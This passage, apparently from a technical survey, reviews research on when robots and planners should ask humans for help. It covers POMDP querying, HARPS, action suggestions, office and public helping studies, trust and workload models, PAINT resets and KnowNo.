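In the trials with a real arm, the robot had four boxes and could ask at most one question. Users could also specify what the finished tower should look like, and the planner maximized the probability of meeting these requirements instead of a total reward. Hoelscher and colleagues asked for the smallest box at each of four heights and ran ten trials per height. The robot built the requested tower in most trials. It succeeded less often and used its question more often when the smallest box was lower down, with more boxes balanced on top of it. The team attributed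 some failures to the materials and to noise in the system that tracked the boxes.

The planner assumed that every answer was correct. Hoelscher and colleagues pointed out that a POMDP can account for wrong answers, but they did not test this. They also left for future work the study of how people respond to different amounts of questioning. Their evidence that targeted queries are less work for people is the number of questions asked, which is a rough measure of effort.

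### HARPS: moving and asking at the same time

Having many possible questions makes planning harder, even if each question is easy to answer. In *Collaborative human-autonomy semantic sensing through structured POMDP planning*, Burks, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) extended the work on the "cop" robot that asks a person where a "robber" is hiding. They noted that a planner can often find the best single question quickly, but that finding the best series of questions is intractable because there are so many possible sequences. With 50 questions to choose from, there are 6.25 million sequences of four.

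Earlier planners had therefore mostly looked one question ahead and chosen the question that would reduce uncertainty the most. The cop's planner instead valued questions by how much they would help catch the robber. To keep the problem manageable, it used a hierarchy that separated choosing a room from searching within it. But it needed the map and the names of all the landmarks in advance.

HARPS (Human-Assisted Robotic Planning and Sensing) lets the person add landmarks during the search. In its test problem, a drone looks for a target that can drive along roads or travel more slowly on foot. The person watches camera views of the area and can draw a shape on the map, label it "Pond", and tell the drone where the target is relative to it. Each new shape also gives the drone more questions to ask.

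The software simplifies the drawing. In one example, it reduced 661 points to the 21 corners of a surrounding polygon and then to four. It then builds a softmax model from the remaining corners, with the labels "near", "north", "south", "east" and "west". The drone can then ask five new questions, such as "Is the target south of the pond?" The person can also mark an area as faster or slower to cross, which changes the transition probabilities.

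At each step, the drone chooses a movement and can also ask a question, so it can fly towards the pond while it waits for an answer. An OPOMDP robot cannot do this. The drone receives a reward of 100 for catching the target and −1 for each question. Ignoring discounting, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of a capture by more than about one percentage point.

Combining the choice of destination with the choice of question greatly increases the number of actions. Suppose the drone has ten possible destinations and the person has drawn ten shapes, which allow 50 questions. If the drone had to either move or ask, it would have 60 actions. Since it can move and either ask a question or ask nothing, it has 10 × 51 = 510, and each further shape adds 50 more. Burks and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but under their definition the number of actions grows linearly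 with the number of shapes. The number of plans several steps long grows much faster. In this example, there are about 130 million possible sequences of three actions.

### Planning while the model changes

HARPS uses POMCP, a form of Monte Carlo tree search that runs while the drone is flying. POMCP needs only a simulator of the current problem, so when the person draws a new shape, the next round of planning includes the new questions. The planner doesn't account for shapes the person may draw later.

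The target keeps moving during planning, so HARPS plans the drone's next action while the drone is still carrying out the current one. The drone's next observation isn't available yet, so HARPS prepares a plan for each likely observation and divides the computing time among these plans according to the observations' probabilities. In 100 simulated searches, the drone caught the target 85 per cent of the time with this method and 76 per cent when HARPS planned without considering the next observation. Burks and colleagues warn that the method will work less well when many observations are possible, because each plan will get less computing time.

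The drone can receive an answer of yes, no or null. HARPS assumes that the person's availability and accuracy are known and constant. Because the assumed availability doesn't depend on where the target is, a null answer doesn't change the drone's belief about the target. This discards some information, because somebody watching seven cameras is more likely to say "I don't know" when the target is out of view. That answer is therefore evidence that the target is somewhere the cameras don't cover.

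### HARPS with simulated and real people

The simulated person in the main test was available 90 per cent of the time and 90 per cent accurate. Across 250 searches of up to ten minutes, the drone caught the target 82 per cent of the time with this person's help and 63 per cent alone. Burks and colleagues also varied the person's true accuracy and the accuracy the drone assumed. A person who was right half the time was no help, but one who was right only 30 per cent of the time could be, because the drone could take a "yes" as evidence for "no". The assumed accuracy had no clear effect overall, although the drone did slightly better when it underestimated the person's accuracy than when it overestimated it.

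Burks and colleagues had 36 people each help the drone in three searches of up to 15 minutes. In one search they could only answer the drone's questions, in another they could only volunteer information, and in the third they could do both. The team also ran 40 searches without a person.

| Condition | Searches | Target caught |
|---|---|---|
| No person | 40 | 47.5% |
| Answers only | 36 | 77.8% |
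| Volunteered information only | 36 | 88.9% |
| Both | 36 | 97.2% |

The paper also gives 45.5 per cent for the searches without a person, but no whole number of captures out of 40 produces that figure. All three kinds of help improved significantly on the drone alone. The ranking among the three is less certain, because volunteered information led to only four more captures than answers did, which could easily be due to chance. Still, the study provides no evidence that questions chosen by the planner were more useful than statements chosen by the person.

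The real participants were also much less available than the simulated one. They answered 57 per cent of the drone's questions on average, and some said they had trouble noticing its questions. Availability had no clear relation to how quickly they caught the target. People who gave more accurate information tended to catch it sooner, but accuracy accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation.

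Drawing more shapes did not reliably help. Simulated people did best when they drew about one per minute, but the study found no best rate for real people. Some real people caught the target in under two minutes after drawing one shape, and others after drawing nine. Three of the four searches with the most shapes failed, and the drone flew the same routes repeatedly. Burks and colleagues attributed this to the large number of actions. That is plausible, because a solver with a fixed time limit can run fewer simulations of each action when it has more actions to consider. But people may also have drawn more shapes because the search was already going badly.

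One participant knowingly gave the drone a false report about the target because it kept flying towards a town with many roads and the participant wanted it to search elsewhere. HARPS cannot represent a suggestion about where to go, so the participant could not ask for this directly. Burks and colleagues noted that truthfully reporting that the target was not in the town would have worked equally well. Other participants also tried to direct the drone and tended to do worse.

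### Suggested actions as evidence about the state

People often find it natural to say what a robot should do, and Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions*, developed a way for the robot to learn about the state from such advice. In their example, a pilot knows that another aircraft is to the left. If an air traffic controller recommends a left turn, the pilot will consider what could make that turn a good idea, such as high ground ahead. Similarly, the robot raises the probabilities of the states in which the suggested action would be best. It then uses the new belief to choose its own action, which may differ from the suggestion.

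This requires a probability for each suggestion in each state. In their simpler model, the adviser suggests the action that the robot's own policy would choose in state s with probability τ, and otherwise picks another action at random:

- P(suggest a | s) = τ if a is the policy's choice in s
- P(suggest a | s) = (1 − τ) / (|A| − 1) for every other action

Suppose τ = 0.9 in the two-office example, the robot has taken B, and somebody tells it to turn B again. B is the correct turn in office 3, so the weights are 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 for office 2 and 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for office 3. The probability of office 3 rises to 0.75, and the robot follows the advice. If the robot had been 95 per cent sure that it was in office 2, the same advice would have raised the probability of office 3 only to 0.32, and the robot would have turned C.

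In their second model, the adviser is more likely to suggest an action the higher its value Q(s, a):

P(suggest a | s) = exp(λ Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(λ Q(s, a′))

This is a softmax again, with values in place of positions. The adviser rarely makes serious mistakes but may confuse two actions that are almost equally good. The parameter λ controls how reliable the adviser is, and a suitable setting depends on the scale of the rewards. With rewards of ±10 for the two turns, the adviser is right 88 per cent of the time at λ = 0.1 and wrong about twice in a billion suggestions at λ = 1.

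Both models assume that the adviser wants the same outcome as the robot, would choose much the same actions, and bases each suggestion only on the current state. They also assume that the adviser knows that state. In the tiger problem, advice from someone who can see the tiger therefore does not mislead the agent, as it could with the earlier methods. If the adviser says "open the left door", the agent correctly takes this as evidence that the tiger is behind the right door.

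The assumption that the robot and its adviser share a goal can fail in an ordinary building. If a visitor thinks the robot is going to the lobby when it is going to a laboratory, the visitor may say "turn left" because that is the way to the lobby. The robot would then become more confident that it is in a place where turning left leads to the laboratory. Asmar and Kochenderfer acknowledge that their method can tolerate poor suggestions but does not protect against an adviser who intends harm.

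The experiments tested the method in Tag and RockSample with a simulated adviser that knew the true state. The table compares an agent without advice, one that followed every suggestion, and one that used the simpler model with τ = 0.99. The number of suggestions includes only those that differed from what the agent was about to do.

| Agent | Tag: reward | Tag: suggestions | RockSample: reward | RockSample: suggestions |
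|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | −10.7 | – | 10.1 | – |
| Follows every suggestion | −1.6 | 3.7 | 16.9 | 8.4 |
| Learns from suggestions | −1.8 | 3.1 | 16.4 | 2.8 |

The agent that learned from suggestions did almost as well as the obedient one, and in RockSample it needed only a third as many suggestions. If the adviser sends the learning agent towards a rock, it can infer that the rock is probably valuable and keep going without further advice. An agent that only obeys learns nothing from the suggestion and may turn back at the next step. The learning agent could still do better than an agent without advice when more than half the suggestions were random.

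The method avoids the planning problem in HARPS because it adds no actions. The agent uses a policy computed without any adviser, and suggestions change only its belief. But the agent cannot plan to ask for advice, and the designer has to choose τ or λ in advance. Asmar and Kochenderfer's later work addressed both limitations with a penalty for each request and a hidden adviser type.

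## Willingness to help: office studies, busyness and trust

A HOP-POMDP assigns each person an availability, an accuracy and a cost of asking, and asking a question does not change these values. When researchers had robots ask real people for help, the responses depended on how the robot worded its question, what the person was doing, and whether the person thought the robot deserved help. Later models add some of these factors to the state, which also changes the mathematics of asking.

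### How the robot words its question

The accuracy of people's answers depends partly on the robot. Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009) studied this in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*, and the same researchers published two experiments on it in 2012. Goodwin (2012) summarized the results in *Ask The Right Question*. In both experiments, participants had a time limit on their own task and could ignore the robot. One of the robots led them through a building and could ask for help finding a room.

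Participants answered more carefully when the robot expressed uncertainty, and the robot had to give context for its question to get a correct answer. They also responded more readily when the robot was uncertain, even though they didn't seem to notice its uncertainty.

For a planner, each wording is therefore a separate query action with its own accuracy. In the two-office example, asking someone who always replies is worthwhile only if the answer is right more than 80 per cent of the time. If a bare "Which office is this?" gets 78 per cent correct answers and a version with more context gets 85 per cent, the robot should ask only the second.

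### Asking for help at Carnegie Mellon

Much of this research involved the CoBots, mobile robots that carried messages and objects around a building at Carnegie Mellon University. Veloso, Rosenthal and colleagues (2012) described CoBot-2 as a deployed service robot that did tasks for the building's occupants, so the people it asked for help could also benefit from its work.

The study of 78 offices that supplied availability figures for the HOP-POMDP found that several occupants were willing to help, but their work schedules limited when they could, and an available person was not always close to the robot. According to Nanavati and colleagues, Rosenthal's office research also found that 37 per cent of occupants noticed the robot but did not interact with it, and that office workers were less willing to help a robot that asked more often.

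The CoBots had no arms, so they also needed people to work the lift. The robot asked its helper to press the call button and hold the doors, drove in, and then asked the helper to press the button for the right floor and hold the doors again on arrival. This was little trouble for somebody already taking the lift, but the robot might wait a long time for one to come. Fetching somebody from an office was quicker but interrupted their work.

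Rosenthal and Veloso asked 50 people 100 questions each about where a robot should look for help. For help with the lift, 60 per cent said the robot should look for someone at the lift before trying an office. For help making coffee, 80 per cent said it should try the kitchen before an office. Most were willing to walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17.4 per cent would come from anywhere in the building.

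Participants' stated willingness to help also depended on whether they were in a meeting, how recently the robot had last asked them, and how often it had asked that week. All three effects were statistically significant. Participants were also less willing to help again if their effort had been wasted. If nobody else had been at the lift, 69 per cent said they would help again within eight hours, compared with 47 per cent if another possible helper had turned up there. These are predictions about an imaginary robot, and people may be less generous in practice.

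Rosenthal and Veloso built the results into a formula for the expected cost of going to a particular office. Slightly simplified, it is

C = travel + α · [ A + w · H + (1 − w) · N ] + (1 − α) · N

Here α is the probability that the person is in, A is the cost of interrupting them, and w is the probability that they agree to help. H covers the walk back to the lift and the chance that the help is unnecessary or unsuccessful, and N is the cost of looking for somebody else. Both A and w depend on how busy the person is and how recently and often the robot has asked.

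The HOP-POMDP combines α and w into a single availability, but keeping them separate is useful. A person who is in 90 per cent of the time and agrees to 30 per cent of requests will help on 27 per cent of visits, while one who is in 60 per cent of the time and agrees to 80 per cent will help on 48 per cent. The robot can improve its chances with the first person by choosing a better moment to ask, whereas with the second it mainly needs to know the person's schedule.

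In simulation and on a real CoBot, the method interrupted few office workers and finished tasks faster than a robot that waited at the lift. However, the formula covers only a single search for help. It accounts for past requests but not for how the current request will affect later ones.

### Asking strangers

Occupants of an office building may come to know its robots, but passers-by have no such history with them. In *I Can't Help Myself!*, Liang, Ricci and colleagues (2025) sent a robot through public areas of two university buildings to ask people for directions. An operator controlled the robot in both conditions. In one, the screen showed the operator's face. In the other, it showed only a sound wave and the voice sounded robotic, so the robot seemed autonomous.

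The robot with a face asked 51 people for directions and received them 34 times, a rate of 67 per cent. The seemingly autonomous robot also received directions 34 times, but it had to ask 151 people, a rate of 23 per cent. These rates are approximate because some people answered in groups and the researchers excluded participants who knew the operator or the project. The gap is still large, and it conflicts with an earlier finding that people helped a robot more quickly if they thought it was autonomous.

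Many of those who refused politely said "no", "I'm sorry" or "I don't know". "I don't know" is an ambiguous observation for a planner. The person may not know the way, in which case the robot might ask them about something else, or they may be politely declining to talk to a robot.

Many answers were also hard to use. In 47 of the 68 conversations in which people gave directions, the words were ambiguous without a gesture, as in "Yeah, that way". A robot that processed only speech would have counted these people as available but learned little from them.

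A robot that doesn't speak gets far less help. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, built a robot that looked like a delivery robot and staged scenes where it stopped in front of a puddle with leaves in it. A pair of lenses flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the obstacle and a request for help. Yu and colleagues wanted people to be moved to help by curiosity rather than obligation.

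In 15.5 hours at three places on a university campus, individuals or groups helped the robot 29 times. Based on average foot traffic, roughly 13,000 people passed in that time, or about 450 for each instance of help. This estimate is rough because the team counted passers-by for only 15 minutes at each place and the robot was not asking the whole time. Adding a waving flag and then a beep did not significantly increase the number of people who got involved.

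Busier places did not produce more help. The busiest path, with 28.2 passers-by a minute, produced 10 instances of help in 5.5 hours, while a sidewalk with 7.3 a minute produced 14 in 6.5 hours. A planner that sends a robot towards crowds to find helpers could easily choose the wrong route, especially if the crowd is on its way to work.

Yu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who noticed the robot but walked on. Nine had not realised that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine knew it needed help but left it alone, mostly because it belonged to somebody else or because they felt unqualified to interfere. A clearer request might have persuaded the first nine to help, but it probably would not have persuaded somebody who thinks it rude to touch the robot.

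### Helpfulness, busyness and frequency of asking

A robot that meets the same people every day can learn which of them tend to help. A single availability figure combines this individual tendency with the effects of the situation, and Nanavati and colleagues wanted to separate the two. They ran their study online, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each participant played an IT administrator who walked between the 31 rooms of a virtual office to maintain computers. A mail robot sometimes asked the participant to lead it to a room, and the participant could do so, click "Can't Help" or ignore it.

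The study varied two things:

- busyness b, the shortest time in which the participant could reach the next task divided by the time available. It was 0 during breaks, 1/7 when there was barely time to help and still do the task, and 1/3 when there was barely time for the task alone.
- frequency of asking ρ, the fraction of the last five encounters in which the robot had asked for help. Each participant met a robot with one of five frequencies, from 0.2 to 1.

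The 140 participants received 1,260 requests. They led the robot to the right room 29.3 per cent of the time, clicked "Can't Help" 21.3 per cent of the time and ignored the robot 45.3 per cent of the time. In the remaining 4.1 per cent of cases, they helped inaccurately or clicked "Yes" by mistake. Wrong help was therefore a minor problem compared with getting no help.

Nanavati and colleagues fitted a logistic model, which turns a score f into a probability of helping:

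P(help) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), where f = h + c₁ + c₂ · b + c₃ · b · ρ

The term h is the person's helpfulness, which the robot can't observe directly. Across the population it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 5.89. The other fitted values are c₁ = −0.05, c₂ = −5.90 and c₃ = −8.60. They give the following probabilities for an average person and for people one standard deviation (about 2.4) above and below average.

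| Situation | Less helpful | Average | More helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free time, any frequency | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Medium busyness, ρ = 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Medium busyness, ρ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| High busyness, ρ = 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| High busyness, ρ = 1 | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Busyness strongly affected people's willingness to help. The frequency of requests had no significant effect by itself, but it interacted significantly with busyness (p = 0.005), an interaction the model represents with the term c₃ · b · ρ. During a break, b is 0, so the term vanishes and frequency makes no difference. When people are busy, frequent requests make them less likely to help. Willingness also varied greatly between people. According to the model, if the robot rarely asks, a helpful person with a tight deadline is about as likely to help as an average person on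 a break.

The evidence about frequency is weaker than the formula suggests. Each participant experienced only one frequency, so the study compared different groups of 28 people and could not observe whether individuals lost patience as requests became more frequent. The observed rates also departed from the downward trend at frequencies of 0.4 and 0.8, departures that the fitted curve cannot reproduce.

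Nanavati and colleagues tested the model on participants whose data they had not used to fit it. The model started with h = 0 for each person and updated h after every response. It predicted 78 per cent of responses correctly, compared with 70 per cent for a model that ignored individual differences and 71 per cent for one that ignored the situation. Because people usually didn't help, always predicting "no help" was right 69 per cent of the time, so using only individual differences or only the situation improved predictions very little.

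### When asking changes the next answer

In a POMDP, the observation function O(s′, a, o) gives an answer the same probability every time the robot asks the same question in the same state. If the state contains only the robot's location, the function can't describe somebody who is less likely to help on Friday because the robot has asked them several times since Monday.

The solution is to add the relevant facts about the person to the state. Let x = (s, h, b, ρ), where s is the robot's location and the other three are the quantities in the helpfulness model. Given x, the probability of an answer is fixed again, so the problem is still a POMDP and the usual algorithms apply. But asking now changes ρ, though not s, so T(x, ask, x) is no longer always 1 and the belief update must include the prediction step again.

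The robot may now do better to save its questions. Suppose it makes two trips in the two-office building. On the first trip it is 90 per cent sure where it is, so an answer is worth 2. On the second it is 75 per cent sure, so an answer is worth 5. Each answered question carries a penalty of 1. The person in either office answers with probability 0.7, or 0.4 if the robot also asked on the previous trip, and answers are always correct.

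| Plan | Gain on first trip | Gain on second trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask on both trips | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Ask only on the second | 0 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | 2.8 |

A planner that models availability as fixed at 0.7 would ask on both trips, with a predicted gain of 3.5. Its actual gain would be 2.3, less than if it had not asked on the first trip. A higher penalty for asking could prevent this mistake, but to set it, the designer would have to know how valuable later questions will be. The surveys in Gao and colleagues' health app posed the same difficulty because their harm also appeared only later.

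### Asking in order to find out who helps

Nanavati and colleagues' planner uses a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), a POMDP in which the hidden quantity is a fixed parameter of the model, in this case h. Each time the robot meets the person, it either asks for help or passes by and tries a room at random, with a 1 in 31 chance of success. If it asks and gets no help, it also tries a random room. The robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the right room and loses 0.2 for each request, whether or not the person helps.

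If only the current encounter mattered, the robot should ask when P(help) · 30/31 exceeds 0.2, or when the chance of help is above about 21 per cent. For an average person on a break, the chance is well above this threshold. For an average person with medium busyness, it is above the threshold only if the robot has asked in at most one of the last five encounters.

When a robot will meet the same person again, it can also use a request to learn whether that person helps. Suppose it believes there is a 15 per cent chance that a new colleague always helps and an 85 per cent chance that the colleague never does. A single request loses 0.05 on average, so a robot that considers only the current encounter will never ask. But if the colleague helps, the robot gains about 0.77 by asking again at the next encounter. This adds 0.15 × 0.77 ≈ 0.12 to the value of the first request, which outweighs the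 0.05 loss, so even one future meeting makes asking worthwhile.

The BAMDP planner can weigh what it would learn from a request against the annoyance the request might cause, whereas LM-HOP relies on random actions to explore.

The robot must also avoid giving up on someone too soon, since people refuse for many reasons the model leaves out. Some participants wrote that they helped if the robot was going their way, and others that they sometimes didn't feel like helping. Nanavati and colleagues therefore added the typical size of the model's errors to the probabilities in Bayes' rule, which slows the learning. If the model gives a very helpful person only a 1 per cent chance of refusing, a single refusal would almost rule out that the person is very helpful. Raising that chance to, say, 10 per cent keeps the possibility open after a refusal or two.

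They tested the planner on 100 new participants in the same virtual office. Each participant met two robots, one with the full model and one with a simpler model. For half the participants the simpler model ignored individual differences (Contextual), and for the other half it ignored busyness and frequency (Individual). Individual is similar to the HOP-POMDP approach, except that it also accounts for its uncertainty about the person. Each robot had 20 encounters with each participant it met.

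| Average per participant | Full model | Contextual | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7.76 | 9.64 | 10.40 |
| Times helped | 3.83 | 3.26 | 3.48 |
| Times not helped | 3.93 | 6.38 | 6.92 |
| Correct rooms | 4.29 | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| Total reward | 2.74 | 1.87 | 1.80 |

People granted about half of the robot's requests when it used the full model and a third when it used the simpler models. Participants noticed the difference, and one said the robot with the full model stopped them "at more appropriate times". The robot's reward with the full model was about 1.5 times as high as with either simpler model, and these differences were statistically significant.

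Fewer requests accounted for around two fifths of the full model's advantage in reward over Contextual and a little over half of that over Individual, so the factor of 1.5 depends on the chosen penalty of 0.2. The rest came from reaching more of the right rooms, about half a room more than Contextual and 0.4 more than Individual, but neither difference was statistically significant. Nanavati and colleagues chose the penalty of 0.2 after simulations in which the robot always asked when the penalty was 0 and never asked when it was 1, whichever model it used.

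Requesting help would be harder in a real office because the robot would have to estimate how busy people are from walking speed, gaze or a calendar, instead of being given this information exactly as the virtual robot was. It would also meet many people, which could make the full model more useful because the robot could choose the most helpful of them. Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could be unfair. Research suggests that women are, or are expected to be, more helpful than men, so the robot might ask women most often. The researchers suggest penalizing repeated requests to the same person as at least a partial remedy.

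### Trust as a hidden state

Requests can also affect what people do when the robot is not asking. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studied a supervisor who watches a simulated robot take objects off grocery shelves. The robot can try to collect an object by itself or ask the supervisor to do it by remote control. If the robot tries, the supervisor can let it continue or take over.

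The team earns 3 points if the robot succeeds by itself and loses 4 if it fails. The team gets 1 point if the robot asks for help and none if the supervisor interrupts. A robot that expects the supervisor to interrupt should therefore ask for help first.

The state of their POMDP has three parts. Trust is either high or low, and the robot cannot see it. The robot can see the other two, which are whether the current object is easy or hard to reach and whether the previous trial was a good or bad experience for the supervisor. Failures, interruptions and requests for help with easy objects count as bad experiences, while requests for help with hard objects count as good ones.

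To fit the model, Mangalindan and colleagues had 39 students supervise the robot for 71 trials each, and kept the data from 33 of them. The robot succeeded on its own with 97 per cent of easy objects and 75 per cent of hard ones. It asked for help at random on 10 per cent of easy objects and 33 per cent of hard ones.

A version of the Baum–Welch algorithm estimated the model's probabilities, because nobody observed trust directly. The algorithm starts with a guess at these probabilities and uses the supervisors' actions to estimate when trust was probably high. It then recalculates the probabilities from those estimates and repeats both steps until the values settle.

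With hard objects, supervisors let the robot continue 94 per cent of the time when trust was high but only 43 per cent of the time when it was low. With easy objects, they almost always let it continue. In the model, trust started high with an estimated probability of 0.82 and then changed.

| Event | High trust becomes low | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success with an easy object | 0 | 0 |
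| Bad attempt at an easy object | 0.71 | 0 |
| Request for help with an easy object | 0 | 0 |
| Success with a hard object | 0 | 0.64 |
| Bad attempt at a hard object | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Request for help with a hard object | 0 | 0.13 |

Mangalindan and colleagues concluded that asking for help with a hard object may increase trust, perhaps because it makes the robot seem cautious. But their estimate of the effect, 0.13, has an uncertainty of 0.17, so the true effect could easily be zero. Low trust was less common in the data than high trust, and most estimates involving it are similarly imprecise.

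They also checked whether the hidden state represented trust. Supervisors rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each shelf, and these ratings were not used to fit the model. The model's median probability of high trust rose with the ratings, although it varied a lot in the middle of the scale and nobody gave a rating below 3.

Under the best policy for the fitted model, the robot never asks for help with easy objects, and it asks for help with a hard one unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. If this probability is 0.82 and the robot fails with an easy object, the probability falls to 0.24. Each request for help with a hard object then closes 13 per cent of the remaining gap to 1, so the robot has to ask for help with eight hard objects in a row before it tries one by itself again.

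A calculation that ignores the future gives almost the same threshold. If the supervisor lets the robot try a hard object, the attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 on average. With probability b of high trust, the expected score for trying is

1.25 × (0.94b + 0.43(1 − b))

which is more than the 1 point for asking when b is above 0.73. The long-term effects of the two choices nearly cancel here. Asking doesn't damage high trust, but trying a hard object restores low trust more often than asking does (about 29 per cent of the time, counting good and bad attempts, against 13 per cent). In this task, the robot benefits from trust mainly because it predicts whether the supervisor is about to interrupt.

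In a second experiment, supervisors worked with both this policy and one that ignored trust, and the researchers kept data from 18 of them. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the other, a statistically significant difference. Supervisors' average reported trust was also higher after working with the trust-aware robot, at 50.7 compared with 44.9.

The policy that ignored trust never asked for help. Mangalindan and colleagues had calculated that attempting a hard object was worth 1.02 points on average, compared with 1 point for asking. A robot that asked about every hard object would therefore have had almost the same expected score as one that attempted them, and supervisors would have had no reason to interrupt it on those trials. Without a comparison to such a robot, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from tracking trust and how much from simply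 asking for help.

These supervisors also differ from office workers in that they took over every time the robot asked, so their availability was effectively 1. Trust influenced when they interfered without being asked. A robot in a corridor would need a model in which trust also affects whether people respond to its requests.

### Workload in robot-assisted feeding

People who can't feed themselves may be willing to answer a robot's questions about their food, but not before every bite. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed penalty for asking with a prediction of the user's workload. The robot arm can pick up a piece of food in six ways, with different fork angles, or ask the user which way to try.

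They treat this as a contextual bandit problem, which is simpler than a POMDP. The robot sees an image of the food, chooses an action and learns whether it worked, and its choice doesn't affect which food comes next. But the user's workload builds up from one question to the next.

To predict the workload of answering a robot's questions, Banerjee and colleagues ran an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without them. In sessions of about an hour and a half, participants answered a robot's questions, usually while doing another task, and rated how demanding this was. The questions ranged from naming a food in a multiple-choice list to explaining why the robot had failed to pick something up. On a scale from 0 to 1, average workload was 0.40 for the people with limitations and the therapists, and 0.36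 for the others, a small but statistically significant difference.

The workload model is a weighted sum over recent questions:

WLₜ = γ · WL₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ · qₜ₋ᵢ + w₀

WL₀ is the initial workload, and q describes each question's difficulty and type and what else the user was doing. The weights wᵢ determine how much a question from i ten-second steps ago still matters. Here γ is a fitted weight, not a discount factor.

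Their algorithm, LinUCB-QG, compares this prediction with the robot's uncertainty about the two actions that seem best. It calculates

G = (optimistic estimate for the second-best action) − (pessimistic estimate for the best action)

and asks if G is greater than the predicted workload multiplied by a constant. For example, suppose the robot estimates that its best action succeeds with probability 0.6, give or take 0.2, and its second-best with probability 0.5, give or take 0.3. G is then 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With a constant of 1, the robot asks if the predicted workload is 0.35 but not if it is 0.45.

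The prediction takes past questions into account, but the rule doesn't plan ahead. A robot that used the rule would ask about a piece of melon now even if that made the user too tired to answer a more important question about a banana later. Nanavati and colleagues' planner plans further ahead, although the algorithm here models the user's burden in more detail.

In simulations with the workload model for people without limitations, LinUCB-QG asked about 87 per cent of foods and had an average success rate of 0.67 per attempt, compared with 0.29 for a fully autonomous robot and 0.73 for one that always asked. With the model for people with limitations, LinUCB-QG asked about a third of foods and its success rate fell to 0.34. It then did slightly worse than both other robots on a combined score for success and workload, although the differences were within the margin of error. The simulations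 therefore don't show a clear benefit for the people the robot is meant to serve.

The experiment with a real arm went better. Nineteen people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, used each method with pieces of banana, carrot and cantaloupe. With LinUCB-QG, the robot mostly asked for help with the banana, which is soft and needs a tilted fork, and usually handled the other foods alone. LinUCB-QG's success rate was 26 per cent higher than the autonomous method's, and it increased workload by 47 per cent less than always asking did.

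The participant with multiple sclerosis reported low workload with all three methods. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that answering was easy in this set-up and that someone who often asks for help in daily life may find a robot's questions less of a burden. A lower burden for such people would be the opposite of the difference they found in the online study, but one participant is too few to tell.

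People's attitudes to requests can also change over a longer period than any of these models cover. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) describes a study in which blind people used a navigation robot over three weeks. They increasingly preferred the robot to ask people blocking its path to move. But when it got stuck beside a slanted wall, they had to explain the problem to actors playing passers-by, who then moved the robot by hand. Several participants said afterwards they would be uncomfortable asking real strangers to do this, especially because the robot was so heavy.

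## Learned policies for requesting help

The helpfulness and trust models describe a person with a formula and a few fitted numbers. A designer has to choose the formula, and many things that make a request worthwhile, such as the shape of the tunnel ahead or the operator's skill, are hard to include in one. Several groups have instead used records of earlier attempts to teach a robot when to ask, or based the decision on a language model's probabilities. Their methods don't need a table of availabilities and accuracies, but most still make assumptions about the helper, which are easier to overlook because they aren't written into the planner.

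### Asking for a reset

A robot that learns by trial and error sometimes gets stuck in a way it can't undo, for example by pushing the object it is practising with off the table. Somebody then has to put the object back, and may have to watch the robot constantly to know when. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduced PAINT, a method that lets the robot request this help.

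PAINT trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the robot can still get back to where it started. The robot asks for a reset when this probability falls below 0.5. The person who resets it also labels some of its recent states as reversible or irreversible. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person only has to find where the change happened. They check the middle state, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. For 25,000 states, this takes at most 15 labels. The robot also learns to avoid irreversible states, because PAINT gives them a lower reward than anything else in the task.

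In simulation, PAINT needed 80 resets and about 1,000 labels to learn to tidy a table, and 124 resets and about 2,100 labels to learn to insert a peg. This is roughly one reset for every 25,000 steps. Xie and colleagues warn that if the robot first meets an irreversible state late in training, the classifier may mistake it for a reversible one and delay the request.

The cutoff of 0.5 does not account for how disruptive a reset is. If an unnecessary reset causes a loss of c and staying stuck causes a loss of L, the robot should ask when the probability that it is stuck exceeds c/(c + L), which equals 0.5 only if the two losses are equal. For example, if an unnecessary reset wastes one minute and staying stuck wastes nine, the robot should ask when that probability exceeds 0.1.

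### KnowNo: asking when several options remain

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions face a different problem, because the instruction itself may be ambiguous. If someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, the robot may need to ask which one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed KnowNo to decide when a robot that plans with a language model should do this. It works as follows:

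1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E for "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each letter a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a cutoff.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose from the remaining options, and the person stops the robot if the right one is missing.

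The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's guesses into sets of options that contain the right one at a chosen rate. The designer collects N example scenarios, labels the right option in each, and gives each scenario a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right option. If the designer accepts an error rate of ε, the cutoff is 1 − q, where q is the k-th smallest score and

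k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

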